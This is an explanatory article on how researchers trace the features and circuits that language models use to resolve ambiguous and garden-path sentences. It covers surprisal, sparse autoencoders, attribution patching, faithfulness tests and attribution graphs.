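# Feature circuits and how language models resolve ambiguous sentences and words

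## What is an ambiguous sentence, and what would it mean for a model to resolve it?

A word, phrase or sentence is ambiguous when it has more than one meaning. "Bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and "The chicken is ready to eat" can describe a hungry bird or a cooked one. People resolve most such ambiguities without noticing them. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, process text from left to right and at each point assign a probability to every possible next word. If the words so far allow two structures or meanings, those probabilities may favour one of them or be spread over both.

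Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's outputs from its internal computations. To study ambiguity, researchers look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to something describable, such as a noun being the object of a verb. They also look for the causal links that join features into a circuit. An ambiguous text allows more than one structure or meaning, called readings, and researchers want to know which of these components push a model toward one reading. Most of the detailed evidence concerns garden-path sentences, which first suggest one structure and later turn out to have another. Psychologists have used these sentences to study human readers since the 1970s, and researchers who study models have taken their test materials, vocabulary and two of their disputes from that work.

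### Kinds of ambiguity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) separates ambiguities of vocabulary from those of grammar. In lexical ambiguity, one string of letters or sounds corresponds to several vocabulary entries, as with "bat" and "bank". Such words are homonyms if their senses are unrelated and polysemes if their senses are related. The senses of "in" are related, for example, because being in a car, in someone's thoughts and in trouble all involve some notion of containment. According to the encyclopedia, many cognitive linguists see no principled way to draw the line between homonyms and polysemes.

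In structural ambiguity, the words can keep their meanings while their grouping changes. A "superfluous hair remover" is either a hair remover that is unneeded or a device that removes unneeded hair. Some structural ambiguities go unnoticed. For example, the grammar of "Someone is in a car accident every 10 seconds" allows a reading in which the same person is in every accident. So a sentence can be ambiguous by the rules of the language and still leave a reader in no doubt about what it means.

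A word can be vague without being ambiguous. "Bald" has borderline cases but only one meaning. "Aunt" also has one meaning and simply omits the detail of which side of the family she belongs to, so a model that lacks this information hasn't failed to resolve an ambiguity.

"Superfluous hair remover" is still ambiguous after its last word, but other ambiguities last for only part of a sentence. *Causality and signalling of garden-path sentences* describes a garden-path sentence as one that has a single structure overall but allows several at some early stage. It also requires the correct early structure to be less likely than the wrong one, since otherwise readers would not be misled. The psycholinguist Thomas Bever introduced the class in 1970. His best-known example is "The horse raced past the barn fell", where "fell" is the main verb and "raced past the barn" means "that was raced past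 the barn".

Temporary ambiguities are common in ordinary language, and Wagers and Dillon (2025), in *Sentence Processing*, trace them to several properties of words and grammar. "Prune" can be a noun or a verb, "play" can appear with or without an object, and "melted" can be a past tense or a participle. English speakers can also drop "that" and "which was" in many places. For this reason, lexical and structural ambiguity often occur together. "The warehouse fires" can continue with "cause a lot of damage" or "many employees each spring", so a reader who chooses a sense for "fires" also chooses a structure.

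### Three garden paths

Three types of garden path have attracted most of the experiments. Each type's name gives the wrong analysis first and the right one second. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, illustrate all three with nearly the same words:

| Type | Sentence | What it first suggests | What it turns out to mean | What removes the ambiguity |
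|---|---|---|---|---|
| NP/S (noun-phrase object or clause) | The girl found the lamb remained calm. | She found the lamb. | She found that the lamb remained calm. | "that" after "found" |
| NP/Z (noun-phrase object or no object) | When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm. | She attacked the lamb. | She attacked, and the lamb remained calm. | a comma after "attacked" |
| MV/RR (main verb or reduced relative clause) | The girl fed the lamb remained calm. | She gave food to the lamb. | The girl to whom someone fed lamb remained calm. | "who was" before "fed" |

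The word "remained" resolves the ambiguity in all three sentences because it needs a subject. In the NP/S and NP/Z sentences, that subject can only be "the lamb", so "the lamb" cannot be the object of the verb before it. In the MV/RR sentence, the subject is "the girl", so "fed" cannot be the main verb and must belong to a shortened relative clause. Human readers slow down at the word that resolves the ambiguity and just after it, compared with readers of the unambiguous versions. According to *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (Zhou, Stanojević and Hale, 2026), the slowdown is smallest for NP/S, larger for NP/Z and largest for MV/RR.

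### What the next word reveals

A language model has no eye movements to record, so researchers study its predictions instead. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, stop each sentence just before the deciding word and compare the probabilities of two continuations. For example, "After the politician signed the bill" could continue with a comma or with "was". A comma ends the opening clause and means that the politician signed the bill. This is the garden-path reading, which later words would rule out in a garden-path sentence. "Was" makes "the bill" the subject of a new clause, so the politician signed something that the sentence does not name. For NP/S beginnings such as "The guitarist knew the song" and MV/RR beginnings such as "The woman brought the mail", a full stop, rather than a comma, indicates the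 garden-path reading.

The probability of the comma or full stop minus the probability of "was" is positive when the garden-path reading is more likely. Changing the verb tests whether this difference depends on the sentence's structure. Replacing "signed" with "rejected", which requires an object, should favour the comma, while replacing it with "arrived", which cannot take an object, should favour "was".

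The test is rough because "was" is only one of many words that could continue the new clause, and adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations would take too much computation. In unambiguous reduced relatives such as "The woman shown the mail", Hanna and Mueller found that both test continuations were improbable and that the model's most likely next word was "to", which fits either reading. They therefore dropped the MV/RR type from their later analyses.

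Resolving an ambiguity therefore means different things at different points in the sentence. Up to "bill", both readings are possible, and resolution is a matter of how strongly the model's probabilities favor one reading and what inside the model causes this. After "was", only one structure is possible, and resolution means that the model's later output fits that structure, for instance its answer to "Did the politician sign the bill?".

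### Surprisal

Psycholinguists connect next-word probabilities to human reading through surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it:

surprisal(wᵢ) = −log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with probability 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. According to surprisal theory, the effort of reading a word is proportional to its surprisal. Surprisal from language models predicts reading times well on ordinary prose.

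Surprisal underpredicts how much readers slow down on garden-path sentences. Timkey and colleagues calculate the gap for MV/RR sentences using data from an experiment by Huang and others, in which 2,000 participants pressed a key to uncover each word. Readers spent over 300 milliseconds longer on the deciding word and the two after it than they did in the unambiguous version. For the language model GPT-2, surprisal over the same words rose by about 4 bits. Elsewhere in the experiment, each extra bit went with roughly 2 extra milliseconds, so GPT-2's surprisal predicts a slowdown of about 8 milliseconds. The human slowdown was nearly forty times as large. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) puts the usual prediction at between a tenth and a thirtieth of the human effect. It also presents a counterexample, so the shortfall is common among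 language models but not inevitable.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that the trouble lies in what surprisal lumps together. If Y stands for the structure of the sentence, surprisal splits into two terms:

surprisal(wᵢ) = KL( p(Y | w₁ … wᵢ) ‖ p(Y | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) ) + E[ −log p(wᵢ | Y, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) ]

The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) is how much the new word changes beliefs about structure. The other term is how improbable the word remains given the structure, averaged over the updated beliefs. "The dog chased the cat" and "The dog chased the table" have the same structure but very different surprisals, and the difference comes from this second term. Zhou and colleagues built a parser that yields a measure of structural change alone, and this measure fitted human reading times on garden paths better than surprisal did.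 A jump in surprisal at "was" therefore does not establish that the model had the wrong structure before it.

### Two disputes about human readers

Theories of reading differ on whether a reader follows one parse (one structural analysis) at a time or several in parallel. Lyn Frazier's Garden Path Theory, from 1979, is the classic serial account. As Wagers and Dillon summarise it, the reader settles on a single analysis as fast as possible, favouring simple structures and attaching new words locally. The reader therefore attaches "the bill" to "signed" immediately. In constraint-based accounts, from the 1990s, the reader keeps several analyses active and ranks them by how well they satisfy grammar, plausibility, frequency and context together. Surprisal theory is also a parallel account, since it assumes a probability distribution over structures.

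The dispute between parallel and serial accounts has been hard to settle because each side can explain much of the other's evidence. *Against Repair-Based Reanalysis in Sentence Comprehension* (Grodner, Gibson and colleagues, 2003) discusses the pair "The gourmet picked by the judges" and "The gourmet selected by the judges". The structures are identical, but "picked" misleads people more because "selected" is more often used as a participle. Frequency affects how the parses are ranked in a parallel account, while in a serial account with an element of chance it affects how often a reader starts on the wrong parse. Reading times averaged over many people look much the same under both accounts.

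Timkey and colleagues tested a related idea, that language models underpredict how much garden paths slow readers because they keep track of more parses than people can. They used recurrent neural network grammars, which predict words and syntactic structure together, so they could cap the number of parses anywhere from 1 to 1,000. Tighter caps increased the predicted slowdown, which peaked somewhere between 2 and 10 parses. But it stayed far below the human slowdown, even when the experimenters removed every parse compatible with the correct reading before the deciding word came. The models gave that word too much probability even under a structure that made it ungrammatical. Limits on parallelism therefore do not explain the gap, and Timkey and colleagues think a separate recovery process may be needed.

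The other dispute is about how that recovery works. In a repair account, the reader keeps the first structure and alters it. In Grodner and colleagues' example, "The Australian woman saw the famous doctor had been drinking quite a lot", a reader who reaches "had" would detach "the famous doctor" from "saw", insert a new clause and make the doctor its subject. The alternative is to process the words again with the same operations as in a first reading, or to switch to a lower-ranked parse that was already available. Grodner and colleagues call this reprocessing. Hanna and Mueller call it reanalysis, a term that psycholinguists also use for recovery of any kind.

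Grodner and colleagues argue against repair partly because it would add operations that first-time reading never requires. The parser would have to find which link to break and where to reattach everything that comes loose. Reprocessing is needed anyway, because almost nothing in the noun analysis of "the warehouse fires" could be kept in the verb analysis. They also insist that the choice between repair and reprocessing is independent of whether parsing is serial or parallel.

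Readers recover from garden-path sentences in different ways, and sometimes only partly. *Deconstructing sentence disambiguation by joint latent modeling of reading paradigms* (Paape, Linzen and Vasishth, 2026) fits a statistical model to data from six experiments. In this model, a reader may be inattentive, avoid the garden path altogether, reanalyse silently, or go back and reread. It predicted the data better than a model based on GPT-2's surprisal. Christianson and colleagues (2001) found that people often finish a garden-path sentence with part of the first misreading intact. After reading "While the team trained the striker wondered...", for example, many people say that the team trained the striker. They may be inferring this from general knowledge, since a team may well train its striker anyway, and Paape and colleagues' model accounts for that inference separately. Christianson and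 colleagues used experiments with a special class of verbs to argue that general inference does not account for the effect.

### How a transformer processes text

The models in question are transformers. A transformer first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, i.e. a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two components. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately: it feeds the vector into a large set of simple units, the neurons, and turns their activity back into a vector of the original size. Both components add their result to the vector already there. This running sum at each position is the residual stream. Leaving aside normalisation and the division of attention into several heads, a layer does the following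 at position i:

xᵢ ← xᵢ + Σⱼ≤ᵢ Aᵢⱼ V xⱼ

xᵢ ← xᵢ + MLP(xᵢ)

The weight Aᵢⱼ sets how much position i takes from position j, and the matrix V determines what it takes. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

The most important part of the formula here is the limit j ≤ i under the sum, which means that position i draws only on itself and earlier positions. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) explains that this restriction, called the causal mask, hides later words from a model whose task is to predict them. It contrasts this with BERT, an older type of model that uses the words on both sides. We can therefore learn little from BERT about reading from left to right.

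The state computed at "bill" thus depends only on "After the politician signed the bill". When "was" arrives, the model computes new states there, which can retrieve information from "bill" through attention, but the states at "bill" don't change. Ding (2026) makes the same point in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* using the sentence "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". Ding notes that the model computes its states for "the deer" as the object of "hunted" before "ran" appears, and that those states remain in the context unchanged.

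The restriction also causes practical problems outside garden-path sentences. In multiple-choice tests that put the answer options before the passage, the states for the options cannot contain anything from the passage. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) reports that repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2% on average. Such repetition is about as close as a transformer comes to rereading, but someone has to add the second copy to the input. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) repeats the whole input, so that every token in the second copy can draw on the entire first copy. *PARTREP* (2026) repeats only the most informative tokens.

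A transformer cannot repair a parse in place, so the terms of the debate over how people recover from a misreading have to be redefined for models. Hanna and Mueller call it repair when the positions from the deciding word onward rely on structural information that the model computed earlier, selecting from it or discounting parts of it. They call it reanalysis when those positions rely only on neutral information, such as the words and their parts of speech, from which the model may build the structure again.

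### From neurons to features

In Pythia-70m, a small open model that Hanna and Mueller study, the state at "bill" is a list of 512 numbers per layer, and no one can tell by looking at them whether they mark the word as an object or as a subject. Earlier researchers tried to interpret individual MLP neurons by searching for the inputs that activate each one most. But networks tend to spread one concept over many neurons and to use one neuron for many concepts. A label for one of these polysemantic neurons explains little. Hanna and Mueller cite a neuron that responds to sentences about the meanings of songs, about objects in containers and about historical dates.

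A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Hanna and Mueller give it in two equations, an encoder and a decoder:

f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The encoder first subtracts b_d, a learned baseline close to the average activation, leaving the ways x differs from that baseline. Each row of the matrix W_e then measures how strongly one pattern is present. Adding b_e shifts each measurement, which in practice sets a threshold, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The result is f, a long list of non-negative numbers. Each column of the decoder matrix W_d is a direction in the model's activation space. The SAE multiplies each direction by its entry in f, sums the results and adds the baseline back. If only entries 7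 and 90 are active, the reconstruction x̂ is the baseline plus directions 7 and 90, each scaled by its entry in f.

Training balances two goals, keeping x̂ close to x and keeping few entries of f active. The SAEs for Pythia-70m have 32,768 entries each, 64 times the length of the vectors they rewrite, and having so many lets a single entry specialise. Technically, a feature is one entry of f together with its direction. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as the word "the" or nouns in object position, but others are hard to describe, and researchers disagree about whether SAE features are the right units. When a feature is zero, its pattern does not set this activation apart from the average, so experimenters can set a feature to zero and treat it as absent, which they cannot safely do with a neuron.

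A circuit is the smallest part of a model's computation that still reproduces its performance on a given task. In a feature circuit, the nodes are SAE features, and a link between two features means that the later one's activity depends on the earlier one's. For garden-path sentences, such a circuit would run from the tokens of "After the politician signed the bill", through features for particular words and grammatical roles, to the probabilities the model assigns to the comma and "was".

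Probes are an older tool for the same purpose. A probe is a small classifier that reads some property from a model's internal states. For instance, it might take the states at "signed" and "bill" and estimate whether "bill" depends grammatically on "signed". Researchers train it on sentences that linguists have already parsed. A successful probe shows that the states contain the information, but Hanna and Mueller warn that probes often pick up information that doesn't affect what the model does. To find out whether the model uses the information, an experimenter has to change the internal states and see whether the model's prediction changes.

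## How is a model's choice of reading traced to a circuit of features?

The most direct way to find the features behind a prediction is to switch each one off and see whether the prediction changes. In Pythia-70m, that would take a very large number of runs. The model has 19 SAEs, one for the embeddings (the vectors that tokens start out with) and three for each of its six layers, covering the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Together they have over 600,000 features. Most are inactive at any given token, but about 900 are active in the attention layers alone, and each would need its own run.

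In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues showed how to estimate all these effects from a small number of runs and link the most influential features into a circuit. Hanna and Mueller then applied the method to garden-path sentences. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced a second method, the attribution graph, which explains the model's output on a single prompt.

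### Choosing a measure

Both the search for features and the later test of the circuit use a number, m, that measures the behaviour being studied. Marks and colleagues developed their method on subject–verb agreement, where a model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The teachers". Their m is the log probability of one verb form minus that of the other. For "After the politician signed the bill", Hanna and Mueller use the probability of the comma minus that of "was".

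Subtracting one continuation's probability from the other's removes influences that they share. A feature that adds 0.02 to both probabilities has no effect on m, however much it matters to the model's output as a whole. But if a feature doubles both probabilities, from 0.02 to 0.04 for the comma and from 0.01 to 0.02 for "was", the difference between them also doubles, even though the comma is still twice as likely as "was". The difference in log probabilities stays the same. A feature can therefore get a high score with plain probabilities without changing the odds between the two readings.

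### Ablation and activation patching

The indirect effect of a feature is the change in m when an experimenter overrides the feature's activation and lets the rest of the model run as usual:

IE = m(x, with a set to a′) − m(x)

Here x is the sentence, a is the feature's normal activation and a′ is the replacement value. The effect is "indirect" because the feature influences m through the model's later computations. For instance, changing a feature at "signed" in layer 1 may alter features at "bill" in layer 3, which then alter the prediction.

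In ablation, a′ is a fixed value, either zero or the feature's average over a dataset, so it carries no information about the sentence. In activation patching, a′ is the feature's activation on another sentence. For example, an experimenter might run Pythia-70m on "After the politician arrived the bill", record a feature's activation at "bill", and insert that value while the model processes the same text with "signed" in place of "arrived". If m drops sharply, the feature carries information about the verb, and the model uses that information in its prediction.

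Patching cannot reveal the effect of a feature that has the same activation in both sentences, such as one that detects the word "the". Swapping the values changes nothing, whereas ablation may show that the feature matters. Marks and colleagues used patching for agreement because "The teacher" and "The teachers" differ only in number. An ambiguous sentence has no such obvious counterpart. "Rejected" forces one reading and "arrived" forces the other, so the result would depend on which version supplied the values. Hanna and Mueller therefore used only the ambiguous sentence and set features to zero.

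Setting a feature to zero does nothing if it is already at zero, so the method cannot identify a feature that would have supported the other reading but stayed off. Patching in a value from a sentence where the feature is active would reveal its influence.

### Estimating many effects at once

Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with a slope. Backpropagation, the procedure that developers use to train neural networks, can compute how steeply m rises or falls with every internal value in a single backward pass through the model. Multiplying a feature's slope by the planned change in its activation gives an estimate of its indirect effect:

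estimated IE = (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

For a pair of sentences, this takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, no matter how many features there are. When a′ is zero, the formula becomes −a · ∂m/∂a. Hanna and Mueller write it without the minus sign, so it estimates how much m would fall if the feature were set to zero.

The estimate assumes that the slope is constant from a to a′, but in a neural network it often isn't. In an invented example, m depends on one feature as m = 1 − exp(−a), and the feature's activation is 2. The curve rises steeply at first and then levels off, so its slope at a = 2 is only 0.135. This small slope makes the feature look unimportant, although removing the feature would reduce m from about 0.865 to 0.

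Integrated gradients correct for this by averaging the slope over several activations between a′ and a:

estimated loss = (a − a′) · average of ∂m/∂a at a′ + (k/10)(a − a′), for k = 0, 1, …, 10

With a′ = 0 and a = 2, the eleven activations are 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 2. The slopes fall from 1 to 0.135 and average 0.446.

| Method | Calculation | Loss in m when the feature is set to zero |
|---|---|---|
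| Actually removing the feature | m(2) − m(0) | 0.86 |
| Slope at a = 2 alone | 2 × 0.135 | 0.27 |
| Average of eleven slopes | 2 × 0.446 | 0.89 |

Marks and colleagues compared such estimates with true indirect effects in Pythia-70m. Plain attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where features mostly detect individual words. It would therefore understate the contribution of a word such as "signed". Integrated gradients were much more accurate there, but they are slower. Their computation grows with the number of slopes, and also with the model's depth because features that depend on one another need separate calculations. Marks and colleagues could use them because their models were small.

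Even perfect estimates would only give the effect of removing one feature at a time. If either of two features is enough to keep the comma likely, removing just one may change little, so both may get low scores.

### From scores to a circuit

A feature may matter in one sentence only because of that sentence's vocabulary, so researchers average the scores over many sentences of the same type. Marks and colleagues treat a feature at the verb and the same feature at the final noun as two separate nodes. Averaging each node's scores requires every sentence to have its verb and final noun at the same token positions. Hanna and Mueller rewrote their test sentences by hand to make the positions match, which is one reason their dataset is small. For ordinary text, where positions don't match, Marks and colleagues sum a feature's effects over all positions before averaging.

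The experimenter then sets a threshold and keeps every feature whose average effect exceeds it in absolute value. A circuit for an ambiguous sentence can therefore include both features that favour the comma and features that favour "was". Hanna and Mueller set the threshold at 0.1 for features and 0.001 for links. Lower thresholds give larger circuits that capture more of the model's behaviour but take longer to interpret. The graph also has nodes for SAE errors, the parts of each activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

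Links get their scores from a chain of slopes. For an earlier feature u and a later feature d, the estimate is

estimated effect of the link = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u′ − u)

Suppose u detects the verb "signed" with an activation of 2, and d detects object nouns. If d rises by 0.5 for each unit of u, and m rises by 0.3 for each unit of d, then setting u to zero lowers m by 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3 through this link. When a link joins the residual stream of one layer to that of the next, part of the influence passes through the attention and MLP features in between. Those features have links of their own, so Marks and colleagues subtract that part to avoid counting it twice. The resulting scores measure how strong a link is but don't show whether features combine like "and", "or" or "not", which Hanna and Mueller note they did not test.

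One circuit that Marks and colleagues found handles sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete", not the nearer noun "managers". They set a high threshold to keep the circuit readable, which left 86 nodes in two pathways. In the first, features that detect whether the main subject is singular or plural feed into features that promote matching verb forms. The second starts the same way but uses features that detect phrase boundaries to carry the subject's number to the end of the relative clause. Much of the circuit reappears for "The secretaries near the cars", which has a different structure but also needs a verb that agrees with the earlier noun.

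### Testing the circuit

To test a circuit, researchers run the model with every feature outside it ablated and check how much of m survives. Faithfulness compares the result with two reference points, the full model M and the model with everything ablated, ∅:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

If m is 2.0 in the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated, and 0.8 with only the circuit C intact, faithfulness is (0.8 − 0.5) / (2.0 − 0.5) = 0.2, which means the circuit recovers a fifth of what the features contribute.

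The faithfulness score can exceed 1. Suppose the baseline m is 0.5, features for the garden-path reading add 3.0, and features for the other reading subtract 1.5, so the full model's m is 2.0. A circuit that contains all the garden-path features and none of the others has an m of 3.5. Its faithfulness is (3.5 − 0.5) / (2.0 − 0.5) = 2, because it lacks the features that lower m. Hanna and Mueller suspect that one of their garden-path circuits scored far above 1 because it was missing features for one of the readings.

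A score of exactly 1 doesn't prove that a circuit is complete, because the effects of missing features can cancel out. If the full model has features that add 3.0 and features that subtract 1.5, its total is 1.5. A circuit whose features add 2.0 and subtract 0.5 has the same total, even though it lacks a third of the support for one reading and two thirds of the support for the other. This is a particular risk with ambiguous sentences, since features supporting both readings are usually active.

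Researchers also calculate faithfulness in different ways, so scores from different papers aren't directly comparable. Marks and colleagues ablate features by setting them to their average at each position, which leaves the model with general information about the task. Hanna and Mueller set them to zero. They also average the faithfulness of individual sentences, so a sentence on which the full model barely differs from the ablated one can produce a huge ratio and distort the result. They use a difference in probabilities to find features, but test the circuit with a difference in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

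Both teams leave the earliest layers intact during the test. Features there mostly detect single words, and the feature for a word that occurs in only one sentence rarely has a high enough average score to be included in the circuit. Without those features, the model would have no information about which words it had received. Faithfulness therefore measures how well the circuit accounts for the later layers when word detection is left intact.

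Another test is to ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model running. If the circuit is complete, the faithfulness of the remainder should be close to zero. In the agreement experiments, removing a few features was enough to destroy the model's performance. When only the circuit was kept, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance on average across four kinds of agreement, but the 86-node circuit described above had a faithfulness of only 0.21. Features can therefore be necessary for a behaviour and still fall well short of producing it on their own.

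Marks and colleagues also tested whether a circuit can guide changes to a model. They trained a classifier to tell biographies of professors from biographies of nurses, using data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses women. The labels could therefore be read as either profession or gender, and the classifier relied mainly on gender. Its circuit had 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, for example because they promoted words associated with women. After they set those 55 to zero, the classifier's accuracy at identifying profession on a balanced set of biographies rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the share of its outputs that matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%.

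### Attribution graphs

Marks and colleagues use SAEs to describe the model's activations at various places, but the original MLPs still do the computing between them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces the MLPs with transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, using a few active features from a large dictionary.

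A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the output of the MLP there and of every later MLP:

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

ŷₗ = Σₖ≤ₗ Dₖₗ aₖ

The encoder matrix Eₗ turns the residual stream xₗ at layer l into feature activations aₗ, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The predicted MLP output ŷₗ is the sum of contributions from the features of layer l and all earlier layers, through the decoder matrices Dₖₗ. If the model carries the same information through several layers, one cross-layer feature can replace a chain of per-layer features, which makes the circuits simpler. However, cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute to train because they have so many decoders.

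Replacing all of a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder produces a replacement model. The best replacement for an 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. That makes it a poor guide to the original, even though the prompts were fairly hard. Ameisen and colleagues had left out those on which the original was more than 80% confident.

They therefore build a separate version for each prompt. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* calls it a local replacement model, as opposed to the full one. At each layer, the local model adds back the difference between the transcoder's prediction and the true MLP output. It also freezes the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original model's run on the prompt. On that prompt, its output is identical to the original model's.

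Freezing the attention weights makes the links between features easy to calculate, because a feature's input becomes a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors. Each contribution is the source's activation multiplied by a fixed weight. For example, an object-noun feature at "bill" might have a threshold of 1. If a verb feature with activation 3 and weight 0.5 contributes 1.5, a noun feature contributes 0.4, and a feature for the start of a new clause contributes −0.6, the total is 1.3 and the object-noun feature is active. Without the verb feature, the total would be −0.2 and the object-noun feature would be inactive.

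The attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the likely next tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. A pruning step keeps the nodes and links that most influence the output, either directly or through other nodes. With the usual settings, pruning removes about 90% of the nodes, and the graph then explains 20% less of the model's behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links often remain, so researchers group features with the same role into "supernodes".

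A local replacement model's output matches the original's by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way. To check whether they do, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the original model and compared the results with the graph's predictions. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has two paths to "basketball", one from "sport" and one from the athlete's name. Suppressing the features on either path strongly affected the model's prediction but had much less effect on the other path's features, as expected if the paths are parallel. Across prompts, the results generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations. But these tests also kept the attention weights frozen, so they could not have revealed effects that depend on changing where the model attends.

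Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that builds, prunes and displays attribution graphs and lets users intervene on features. It works with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders and handles models of up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open-source tools. Users can also generate graphs in a browser through Neuronpedia, a site that hosts feature descriptions for open models. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others, in a joint report from five organisations that had worked on reproducing the method, found that cross-layer transcoders generally gave better graphs than per-layer ones, though not dramatically so.

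Error nodes are a persistent problem because nothing in the graph explains where they come from. Researchers track them using the replacement score, the share of influence from the prompt to the output that never passes through an error node. Making the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's does not necessarily improve this score. In one experiment from the joint report, further training on GPT-2 cut the divergence between the two models' predictions from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) sets one limit on the number of active features across all layers instead of a fixed quota for each layer. At 360 active features per token, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 across 100 prompts.

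### What each method reveals about an ambiguous prompt

Applied to "After the politician signed the bill", the two methods answer somewhat different questions.

| | Sparse feature circuit | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the features | SAEs on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream | Transcoders that replace the MLPs |
| Usual input | Many sentences of one type | One prompt |
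| What it explains | The difference between two continuations | The most likely next tokens |
| Links between features | Estimates based on slopes | Exact, given frozen attention |
| Changes in attention | Included in a feature's total effect | Left out |

A sparse feature circuit starts from the contrast between the comma and "was", so each feature has a sign that shows which reading it favours. An attribution graph normally covers the most likely next tokens. By default, Hanna and colleagues include ten, or only as many as it takes to reach 95% of the probability if that is fewer. If "was" is too unlikely to be included, the graph won't show why the model gave it any probability. The user can instead trace the difference between two logits, which is close to the question Hanna and Mueller asked.

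Averaging over many sentences picks out features that the model uses for NP/Z ambiguities in general, but it can blend several mechanisms if different verbs trigger different ones. A graph of one prompt avoids this blending but can't show that the model handles other sentences the same way. Lindsey and colleagues describe these graphs as execution traces. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds numbers in general. To make a claim about NP/Z sentences in general, a researcher would have to compare graphs of many of them.

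The most important difference for sentence structure may be that an attribution graph treats the attention weights Aᵢⱼ as given. It can show that information flows from "signed" to an object-noun feature at "bill", but not why "bill" attended to "signed" instead of "politician". If the model's reading depends partly on which earlier word it attends to, the graph misses that step. Ameisen and colleagues ran into this problem when a model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and they suspect that it acted mainly by directing attention.

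Marks and colleagues don't freeze attention, so a feature's score reflects any effect it has on the prediction by redirecting attention. But the score doesn't separate the feature's influence on where the model attends from its influence on what information the model moves from there.

### Why one word attends to another

Before a model sets the weight Aᵢⱼ, an attention head (one of several attention units that work side by side in a layer) calculates a score for each earlier position:

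sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W xⱼ

The vector xᵢ acts as a query, xⱼ acts as a key, and the matrix W determines which queries match which keys. The head then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use the fact that this formula splits neatly into features. If xᵢ is a sum of features with activations a and directions v, and xⱼ is a sum of features with activations b and directions u, then, apart from bias and error terms,

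sᵢⱼ = Σₚ Σᵣ aₚ bᵣ (vₚᵀ W uᵣ)

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, one at the position that attends and one at the position it might attend to. For "bill" and "signed", a researcher might look for a large term that pairs a noun feature with a feature for verbs that take objects. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each link in the graph, so researchers know which heads to examine.

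The researchers tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, with a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The model continues with "Sally". The original attribution graph had a strong link from the first "Sally" to the prediction, which showed only that the model repeated the name because it attended to it. Breaking down the attention scores showed that the relevant heads matched the second "Aunt" with names of any kind and, more specifically, with names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and instead predicted common names for aunts. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, probably because other heads compensate when one stops attending.

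Answering a multiple-choice question is closer to choosing between two readings. Asked when the Second World War ended, the model attended to the option "1945" because certain attention heads responded to a "correct answer" feature there. Suppressing this feature on the correct option and adding it to another changed the model's answer. But the researchers could not fully trace how the model identified the correct option, because error nodes hid the earlier steps.

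The method explains the attention scores better than it explains the final weights. Since the weights add up to 1, "bill" may attend strongly to "signed" because the two match well or because "politician" matches badly. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the contributions for both words, but finding the important negative contributions still takes manual inspection. They also went back from transcoders to SAEs on the residual stream of every layer to attribute links to individual heads, so the links through the MLPs are no longer linear.

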